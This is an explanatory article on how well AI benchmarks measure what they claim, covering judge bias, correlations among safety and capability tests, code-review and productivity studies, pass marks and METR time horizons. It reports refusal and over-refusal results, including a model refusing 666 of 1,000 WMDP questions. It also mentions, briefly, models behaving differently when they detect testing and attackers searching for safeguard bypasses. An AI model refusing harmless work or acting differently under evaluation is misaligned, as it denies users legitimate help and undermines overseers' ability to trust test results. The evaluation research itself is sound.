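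Some disagreements between judge models and people follow a pattern. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that judge models can rate an answer higher because it comes first or because it is longer. Evaluators can reduce the order bias by running each comparison in both orders, but adding items or runs will not remove the length bias. Caban also describes a study of toxicity judgements across 60 language varieties, in which agreement between models and people differed systematically between dialects. A single average kappa hides such gaps. Any consistent bias also becomes more damaging once developers train their models to score well with the judge.

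Human and machine judges could agree perfectly and still be judging the wrong material, such as conversations that no real customer would have. On τ-bench, for example, an AI agent serves customers played by a language model. Caban cites Seshadri and colleagues, who found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

### Comparing a test with other tests

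Psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a further check in 1959. Tests of the same construct should correlate strongly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different constructs less strongly (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. Models that do well on one should do well on the other. But if the mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with scores on geography trivia, there is little evidence that either benchmark measures anything specifically mathematical.

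The most extensive study of this kind for AI is the one by Desai and colleagues, who ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They had no benchmark already known to be valid that they could use as a standard. They therefore grouped the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as reasoning, bias and refusal (declining harmful requests), based mostly on what the makers said they measured. They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a rank correlation:

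ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The study dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four, including bAbI, on which the required answer format distorted the rankings. On ten others, its rankings mostly matched those in Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, with an average correlation of 0.74. This check is weak because the two studies shared only three models.

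On the 48 remaining benchmarks, capability tests with the same label agreed much better than safety tests did, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Tests of refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) often had correlations near or below zero with other tests with the same label. A model that ranks high on one bias test may rank low on another, so anyone who calls it "less biased" needs to name the test.

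Capability tests have the opposite problem. Excluding summarisation, two tests with different labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label. If a model improves on one reasoning benchmark, a reader therefore has about as much reason to expect it to improve on a knowledge benchmark as on another reasoning benchmark.

### Looking at individual items

Two tests can rank models similarly while the models succeed on different kinds of item. Desai and colleagues checked for this with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. They used its simplest form:

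P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1.

For each pair among the 37 benchmarks with suitable right-or-wrong scores, they did the following:

1. They put both benchmarks' results in one table and hid 20% of the entries.
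2. They gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks and predicted the hidden entries.
3. They gave each model a separate ability for each benchmark and predicted the entries again.
4. They compared how well the two sets of predictions separated correct answers from wrong ones, using AUC-ROC (AUC for short).

If separate abilities predict much better, the two benchmarks probably don't measure the same thing.

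| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning test from another. The last row shows that the method can find a difference when there is one. *Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests, and researchers test for it because a model can score perfectly on refusal by refusing everything. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42.

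### One general ability or several?

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove they are the same thing in a language model. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Larger models trained on more text may similarly improve at many unrelated tasks at once. Desai and colleagues acknowledge they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may drive scores on many of their benchmarks.

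The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to account for model size, using results from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Subtracting the score that a model's size would predict lowered the correlation to 0.48, so size explains part of the overlap, but much of it remains.

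The thesis further argues that the single general ability found in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for size. An ordinary statistical model attributed 72% of the variation that the tasks share to one factor. A model that included size and used an S-shaped relation between ability and score found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But the S-shaped model without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the general factor seems to have split mainly because of the change in the curve. The thesis also claims that its method predicts scores on new tasks better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

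### Safety scores that follow capability

The same overlap is a greater concern when a test is supposed to measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. A company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, which correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test. The average difference was only 0.04, and it was calculated without regard to the direction of the correlations. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One of the tests of unsafe behaviour, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a model that knows more science looks more dangerous. The researchers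 also counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score doesn't show how much it knows.

Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Burnell and colleagues had also grouped BBQ with reasoning in an earlier analysis of different data.

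This comparison is a weak test, because the results of the bias tests barely agree with each other and almost any test that depends on reasoning could fall closer to the reasoning group. The gym example is still a good argument that accuracy mixes two things. This matters in practice because, of the bias benchmarks the study tracked, the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases included only BBQ accuracy. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

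The study makes the same claim about a fairness test from DecodingTrust, in which models guess whether a person earns over $50,000 and lose points if their guesses differ by race or sex. A model that has learned more about real inequality may do worse. The result is plausible but statistically weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose this test after seeing in the same data that its scores correlated with knowledge.

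### When the format drives the result

Two tests can also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues compared bias scores for race and gender within and across benchmarks. If the scores measured racial and gender bias, two tests of gender bias should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same bias from different benchmarks. A model may well treat race and gender similarly, which could explain the agreement within a benchmark but not why two tests of gender bias disagree.

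They then took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tested what best predicts how similarly two benchmarks rank models. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, and grading by a language model), sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a label, 0.28 against 0.14. When they distinguished only grading by a language model from everything else, format had a weight of 0.53 and the label had none.

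The second result is less convincing than it first appears. Every test in this comparison that used a language model as judge was a refusal test, and only one refusal test used another format, so the analysis had little information for separating the effect of format from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests. But choosing the safer of two replies is a different task from declining a harmful request, so this difference may not be due to format alone. A better experiment would put the same requests to the same models in both formats.

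Eight of the nine main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. All nine held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another model on four benchmarks.

### When tests should disagree

A weak correlation between two tests named for the same ability can have several causes, and only some of them are faults. One cause is noise. Suppose two tests do measure the same ability, but repeating either one gives results that correlate at only 0.5. The two tests can then be expected to correlate with each other at no more than √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. A test's agreement with other measures therefore means little unless the test gives consistent results when repeated.

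Another cause is that people use one word for different things. Desai and colleagues had to use broad labels because many developers don't say precisely what their tests are meant to measure. Two tests of "bias" may both be sound but correlate weakly if one concerns stereotypes in stories and the other hiring decisions. The researchers therefore don't treat the weak correlations among safety tests as evidence that the tests are badly made.

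Some constructs also combine parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborn babies. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. A baby with a good heart rate and poor breathing needs help, so breathing belongs in the score even if it correlates weakly with the other signs. A safety score that combines privacy, refusal and bias may be similar. Item response theory in the form used here assumes a single underlying ability, so it would flag such a score as a problem even if the score served its purpose well.

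Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by saying before they collect results which tests should agree and which should not, as in the networks of expected relations that Freiesleben recommends. Researchers who built over-refusal tests came close to this. They set out to detect a failure that refusal tests miss, and their tests do rank models very differently from refusal tests. In the study, OR-Bench, one of these over-refusal tests, fitted its own label much better than it fitted "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension". A developer with a new benchmark can run the same check fairly easily, because Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores.

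## Do high scores predict usefulness outside the test?

Tests can agree with one another without predicting anything their users care about, and different users need different predictions. A software company deciding whether to hand its bug reports to an AI agent needs to know roughly how many the agent will fix. A company that has already decided to buy an agent only needs to know which one is best. A test that overstates every agent's success rate by 30 percentage points would mislead the first company but still rank the agents correctly for the second. A test that predicts success rates to within 5 percentage points would help the first company, but not the second if the agents on sale differ by only 2.

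### Code that passes and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from software projects, so their maintainers can judge whether they would accept a model's fix. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Five models wrote the patches, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

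Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the bug.

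METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI found that some of these tests reject correct solutions, so this assumption could make the models look worse than they are. But when maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, they found acceptable ones for only one of 27 issues, and correcting for this hardly changed the result. A more important limit is that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

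A company could subtract the gap and still use the score for prediction if the gap were always the same size. METR found that the gap grew by about 10 points a year, but this is weak evidence because the trend mostly disappears among models that led the field at their release. The gap does seem to depend on the task. In 2025, METR had tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 harder tasks, whose human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 lines in the later study. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's own reviewers thought none of its patches were ready to merge.

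The reviews also help in choosing between models, because test scores can miss differences in code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

### When a person uses the system

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but many people use models to help them do something themselves. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control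 group used whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details when describing the problem, and they did not always use the model's correct suggestions. Neither the models' results on medical exam questions nor conversations in which another model played the patient predicted these failures. The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and the models date from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current chatbots. But a better exam score would not show that the problem had gone away, because the exam supplies the details that real users leave out.

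Programmers' results were also worse than the scores suggested. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. At the time, the best models could resolve about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

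METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to save time. The developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial is therefore poor evidence about today's tools, but it shows that a model can solve half the problems in a benchmark without saving experienced programmers any time.

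### Building usefulness into the test

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) aims to make scores a better guide to usefulness by testing models on paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A model might have to produce a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work as good as the professional's or better.

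When GDPval launched, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. This does not mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of these people's jobs. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model submits its work once. Real professionals often have to find out what the client wants, talk to colleagues and revise a draft. The scoring also treats a slightly worse report the same as one with a disastrous mistake. The experts agreed only 71% of the time about which piece of work was better, so a small lead on GDPval may mean little.

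The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS and Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects took people an average of 29 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Both figures are a year old and should not be used to describe current systems. But GPT-5 scored 38.8% on another test of professional work at about the same time, so "professional work" is too broad a description of what either test predicts. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer and used more kinds of file, and a single serious fault could make the result unacceptable.

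Expert comparisons are expensive, which encourages evaluators to automate them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists its own automated version, GDPval-AA, among the evaluations outside its main index. METR suspects that GDPval-AA overstates real usefulness much as SWE-bench Verified does, but has not tested this.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that people have been trying to predict models' scores when they should be predicting their ranking. Scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking often does. Researchers who want to know which method to build on need only the ranking.

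His main evidence comes from image recognition, where models lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test but kept their order. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had taken the new images from the same website and period as the originals, yet the drop was about as large as the field's previous five years of progress. But the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

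new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test should therefore get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% about 57.5%. Their order stays the same, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.1. A few models near the top changed places. The original leader came third and the model originally in fourth place came first, but their scores on the old test had been only 0.4 points apart.

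Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. They could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by keeping only the easiest new images, so the accuracy figure depended on small details of how people had selected the pictures. The slope of 1.11 is evidence against another explanation, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over years of reuse. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

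Rankings stayed the same even under a much larger change. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This argument does not justify every ranking. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) points out that a ranking is itself a measurement and needs its own evidence of validity. The paper compares two systems, LingMess and LinkAppend, that work out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. LingMess beats LinkAppend by 65.5 to 64.3 on a set of literary texts, but the order differs on other data. Its lead may come from the labelling rules, because LingMess tends to mark fewer words and the literary dataset labels only some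 kinds of reference, so a system is penalized less there for what it misses.

### Do rankings of language models transfer?

In the ImageNet era, competing models normally trained on the same images. Language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, so one may have had far more training on a task than another. Hardt compares this to a worse student who has prepared well beating a better one who hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that these differences in training can explain why one family of models seems better than another. They also found that sudden jumps in ability largely disappear after adjusting for these differences, including some jumps that the choice of metric cannot explain.

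One proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a share (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so the average share rose from 76% to 88%.

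Choosing the practice material is difficult, however. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on which data they used to train it. They propose a method that needs only one solved example:

1. They train the model on that example, so that it learns the format of the task.
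2. They let it practise on the benchmark's other questions without showing it the answers. It earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often.
3. They score its answers.

Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, were very different before this training and much more similar after it. The training also nearly removed the average lead of 27 points that specially trained reasoning models had over the basic version of a 7-billion-parameter model. The original lead comes from the developers' published scores, so differences in test settings may explain part of it. Models that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, which suggests that learning from those answers did more than familiarise them with the test.

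Equal practice makes rankings more consistent, but the new rankings show which model is best after further training, which matters mainly to a company that plans to train a model on its own data. A company that will use a model as it comes should care about the original ranking, because a well-prepared model is more useful to it. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging models that are ready for use.

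Without equal practice, the evidence is mixed. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested how well models add logging statements, which record what a program is doing. The same two models came top in every programming language, but the order of the others varied. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of bibliographic tasks, ranked 24 models in much the same order as two collections of real texts did. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, its rank correlations with the two collections were 0.88 and 0.78. *SHELF* tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison, and these may behave differently from chatbots.

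In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) report a less encouraging result. They tested 23 openly available models on four popular common-sense benchmarks and compared the rankings with those on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. A model's position shifted by six places on average. The overlap between the top threes, measured as the number of shared models divided by the number of distinct models across both lists, never averaged more than 0.25. Two lists that share one model score 0.2, so picking the top three on a benchmark would typically have missed two of the three best models for the task.

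Two of the eight tasks were much more predictable than the rest. In one, the model must identify a character's false belief, and in the other (TRIP), it must judge whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. But a general knowledge test also predicted the false-belief task well, and no link between the common-sense benchmarks and the tasks remained statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans accounted for model size, family and general ability. The cleaned versions of the benchmarks mostly ranked models as before, and none was systematically better at predicting performance on the tasks.

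Some of these weak correlations may be noise, since one of the eight tasks had only 31 items and another had 60. The tasks are multiple-choice tests, so the study measures how well benchmarks predict other benchmarks, which is easier to check than how well they predict real work. Hardt's claim about rankings therefore has good support for image classifiers, and for language models after equal practice. Buyers comparing language models as companies sell them need evidence from tasks like their own.

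### When sound inferences don't join up

Evaluators rarely have a single study linking a benchmark to real use, so they usually combine several. For example, they might argue that a model scores well on legal questions, that lawyers catch most of its mistakes, and that its reviewed work will therefore be reliable. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows why this reasoning can fail even if every study is correct. Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones *projectible* if the evidence justifies it, and argues that a chain of two projectible inferences is not necessarily justified.

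The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that the same observations always fit several generalisations. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. That score fits the claim that the model reasons well about law, but also the claim that it answers well only when someone has already found the right texts. More questions of the same kind can't show which claim is right, and a law firm that wants the model to search for cases needs to know.

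A chain of studies can fail when the studies leave a gap between them. In an example from Reynolds, the first study does not test searching, and the second, which counts only invented citations, finds that lawyers catch 99% of them in a product's drafts. If the product overlooks an important case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective despite the lawyers' review. Reynolds suggests checking the system, the range of cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period at every join between studies.

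Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented content because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found invented content in more than 17% of answers.

The other kind of failure is harder to spot, because the studies match on all five points. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos, and lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts overall:

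| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | higher | lower |
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Typical defect | missing case | invented citation |
| Defects caught | 5 | 40 |
| Defects left | 5 | 0 |
| Defects predicted from the 90% average | 1 | 4 |

The benchmark correctly predicts that A's drafts have fewer defects, and the 90% is also correct. Yet the combined prediction gets both numbers wrong and reverses the order of the systems, because A's mistakes are harder to notice. Reynolds expresses the general point with a formula:

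P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B), summed over all draft outcomes D

B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft and Z is the state of the final memo. Studies of lawyers' reviews usually estimate P(Z | D), which averages over systems. That estimate can safely replace P(Z | D, B) only if the benchmark score gives no further information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known.

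Kane's approach already requires evaluators to state every assumption, and Reynolds agrees that it has room for these assumptions. He presents his checks as a systematic way to find them. This is useful when a developer runs one study and a customer runs another, since neither sees the whole chain.

A firm can also avoid most of the chain by testing the complete system on its own work. In Reynolds's invented example, a firm checks 200 reviewed memos about termination clauses and finds one defective, which is within its limit of 3%. Of 200 memos about notice periods, 18 are defective, so the firm shouldn't use the system for that topic. It can act on these results without deciding whether the model has a general ability to reason about law. The results don't validate the developer's benchmark, though, because a trial of one system can't show whether systems with higher scores do better on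 the firm's work.

### Cost, speed and telling systems apart

Local trials and expert reviews take time and money, so evaluators often choose a metric for practical reasons. A computer can run SWE-bench's tests on every new version of a model, while METR had to recruit maintainers and pay them by the hour. Gevers and Daelemans scored answers by the probability that a model assigned to each option, partly because this gives the same result every time and works for many kinds of tasks. Such reasons can justify running a metric often, but they are not evidence that it predicts usefulness outside the test.

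Evaluators who use a language model as a judge can correct its biases with a small set of human labels. But Hardt reports in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that when the tested models are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. In that case, an evaluator with 500 expert judgements could get at most the precision of 1,000, however many answers the judge grades.

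A metric also needs enough power to separate the systems being compared. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours, twice the previous leader's figure. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The test showed that the model was better than earlier ones, but not by how much.

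Harder tasks would narrow that interval without making the test more like ordinary work. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people, have changing goals and produce results whose quality people can dispute. A metric can separate systems very precisely by a property that has little to do with how they handle such tasks. Cheap benchmarks may still help a buyer decide which systems to try first, but the results on common-sense tests are a reason to shortlist more than three.

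## How is a pass mark justified?

A test can rank systems correctly without showing what score is high enough. People defend pass marks on four main grounds: human performance, tolerable risk, statistical demonstration and convention.

### Matching human performance

"As good as a person" is a clear standard only if it specifies which person or group the system is compared with. Suppose ten radiologists read the same scans. On average they get 82% right, the best of them gets 91%, and a majority vote of all ten gets 94%. A model that gets 88% right does better than the average radiologist but worse than the best one and the group. A hospital with one radiologist on duty could reasonably set the pass mark at 82%, but a hospital where several specialists discuss each scan would lower its standards if it used the same mark.

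When a pass mark is based on human results, the conditions of the human test also matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It asks developers without human results to explain why and to say what they compared the model with instead. A developer could report all this and still have a poor baseline, but readers would at least know if, for example, the mark was based on three students without internet access.

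METR rates software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. It uses these times to express an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task the system can complete. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the other 26.

METR also averages only the successful human attempts. If two of five programmers finish a task in three hours and the other three give up after eight, METR counts it as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed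 by less than 10% in every variation, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could also affect the doubling time.

Human performance is rarely perfect. The maintainers in METR's patch study turned down nearly a third of the human-written patches, so people would also have missed a pass mark of 100%. Matching human performance doesn't guarantee that a system is safe enough, because a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the kind of mistake that a second doctor often catches in a colleague's work.

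### Working back from tolerable harm

Instead of asking what people achieve, an organisation can decide how much harm it will accept and work out the failure rate that this allows:

p ≤ T / (N · h)

The highest acceptable failure rate is T/(N × h), where T is the number of serious harms the organization using the system tolerates in a year, N is the number of uses in a year, and h is the probability that a failure leads to serious harm. Suppose a hospital wants software to suggest drug doses 5,000 times a year. Pharmacists catch most wrong doses, so only 1 in 50 seriously harms a patient, and the hospital tolerates one such harm a year. The software may then fail in at most 1/(5,000 × 0.02) = 1% of cases.

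The pass mark depends on how carefully pharmacists check the doses, how often the software is used, and how many harms are tolerated. If pharmacists come to trust the software and check less carefully, so that 1 in 10 wrong doses harms a patient, the allowed error rate drops to 0.2%. If a chain of hospitals uses the software 100,000 times a year and still tolerates only one harm, the original 1% becomes 0.05%. The chain might argue that it treats 20 times as many patients and should tolerate 20 times as many harms, which would keep the rate at 1%. The formula can't settle whether the number of tolerated harms should grow with the number of patients, but it shows that this is the point in dispute, much as weighing misses against false alarms did for the clinic's detector.

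### Demonstrating a low failure rate

The hospital still needs evidence that the software meets its 1% limit. Suppose it runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When none of n trials fails, the upper bound at this confidence level is about 3/n. The hospital would need about 1,500 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 6,000 to show that it is below 0.05%. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

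No finite test can show that a system's failure rate is zero. Vendrow and colleagues required a perfect score on their 274 cleaned GSM8K problems, but even that would only put the error rate on such problems below about 1.1%.

The bound applies to a mix of cases like the one in the test. Suppose the software fails on 30% of doses for newborns and never on other patients. If newborns make up 2% of the test cases, the failure rate in the test is 0.6%, and the software has a 16% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A children's hospital where newborns are 20% of the patients would see failures in 6% of cases, six times the supposed limit. A thousand more trials with the original mix would probably expose the fault but still give the wrong rate for the children's hospital.

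Repeating cases can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 300 trials are 30 cases run ten times each, and the software always handles a given case the same way, the hospital effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%.

Random tests can understate the risk from attackers, who choose their cases. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 300 random requests has a 97% chance of missing this weakness, but an attacker who tries 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of finding it. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for that.

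### METR's time horizon

Some pass marks rest mainly on convention. Researchers use the same round number because others do, which at least lets them compare results over time. The 50% in METR's main measure looks like such a number, although there is a statistical argument for it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

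1. METR measures or estimates how long each task takes people.
2. It runs the model about eight times on each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task has a 35% chance on a four-hour one.

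The same curve gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ H − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, and

t₈₀ = H / 2^(ln 4 / β)

METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes. For two invented slopes, the formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
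| 50% | 162 minutes | 162 minutes |
| 80% | 33 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99% | 48 seconds | 7 minutes |

The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on tasks near that length. An estimate of the 99% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve and on a few surprising failures. If even 2% of the tasks are faulty, a perfect model could not reach 99% at any length. These are good reasons to measure a model at 50%, but they don't show that 50% is a good standard for its work.

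The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is especially uncertain, since a slight change in a model's ability could change it greatly.

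### Is half the time enough?

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip raises the objection that many real tasks need more than 50% reliability, and points to METR's chart for 80%. METR publishes results for both levels in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% results answer the objection for people who can accept one failure in five, but not for users who need greater reliability, such as a hospital.

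A 50% success rate can be useful when checking the results takes little effort. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, a programmer with a reliable test can retry, and three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. The 50% horizon can be the same in both cases, so anyone who plans to rely on retries needs to see how results vary between runs of the same task.

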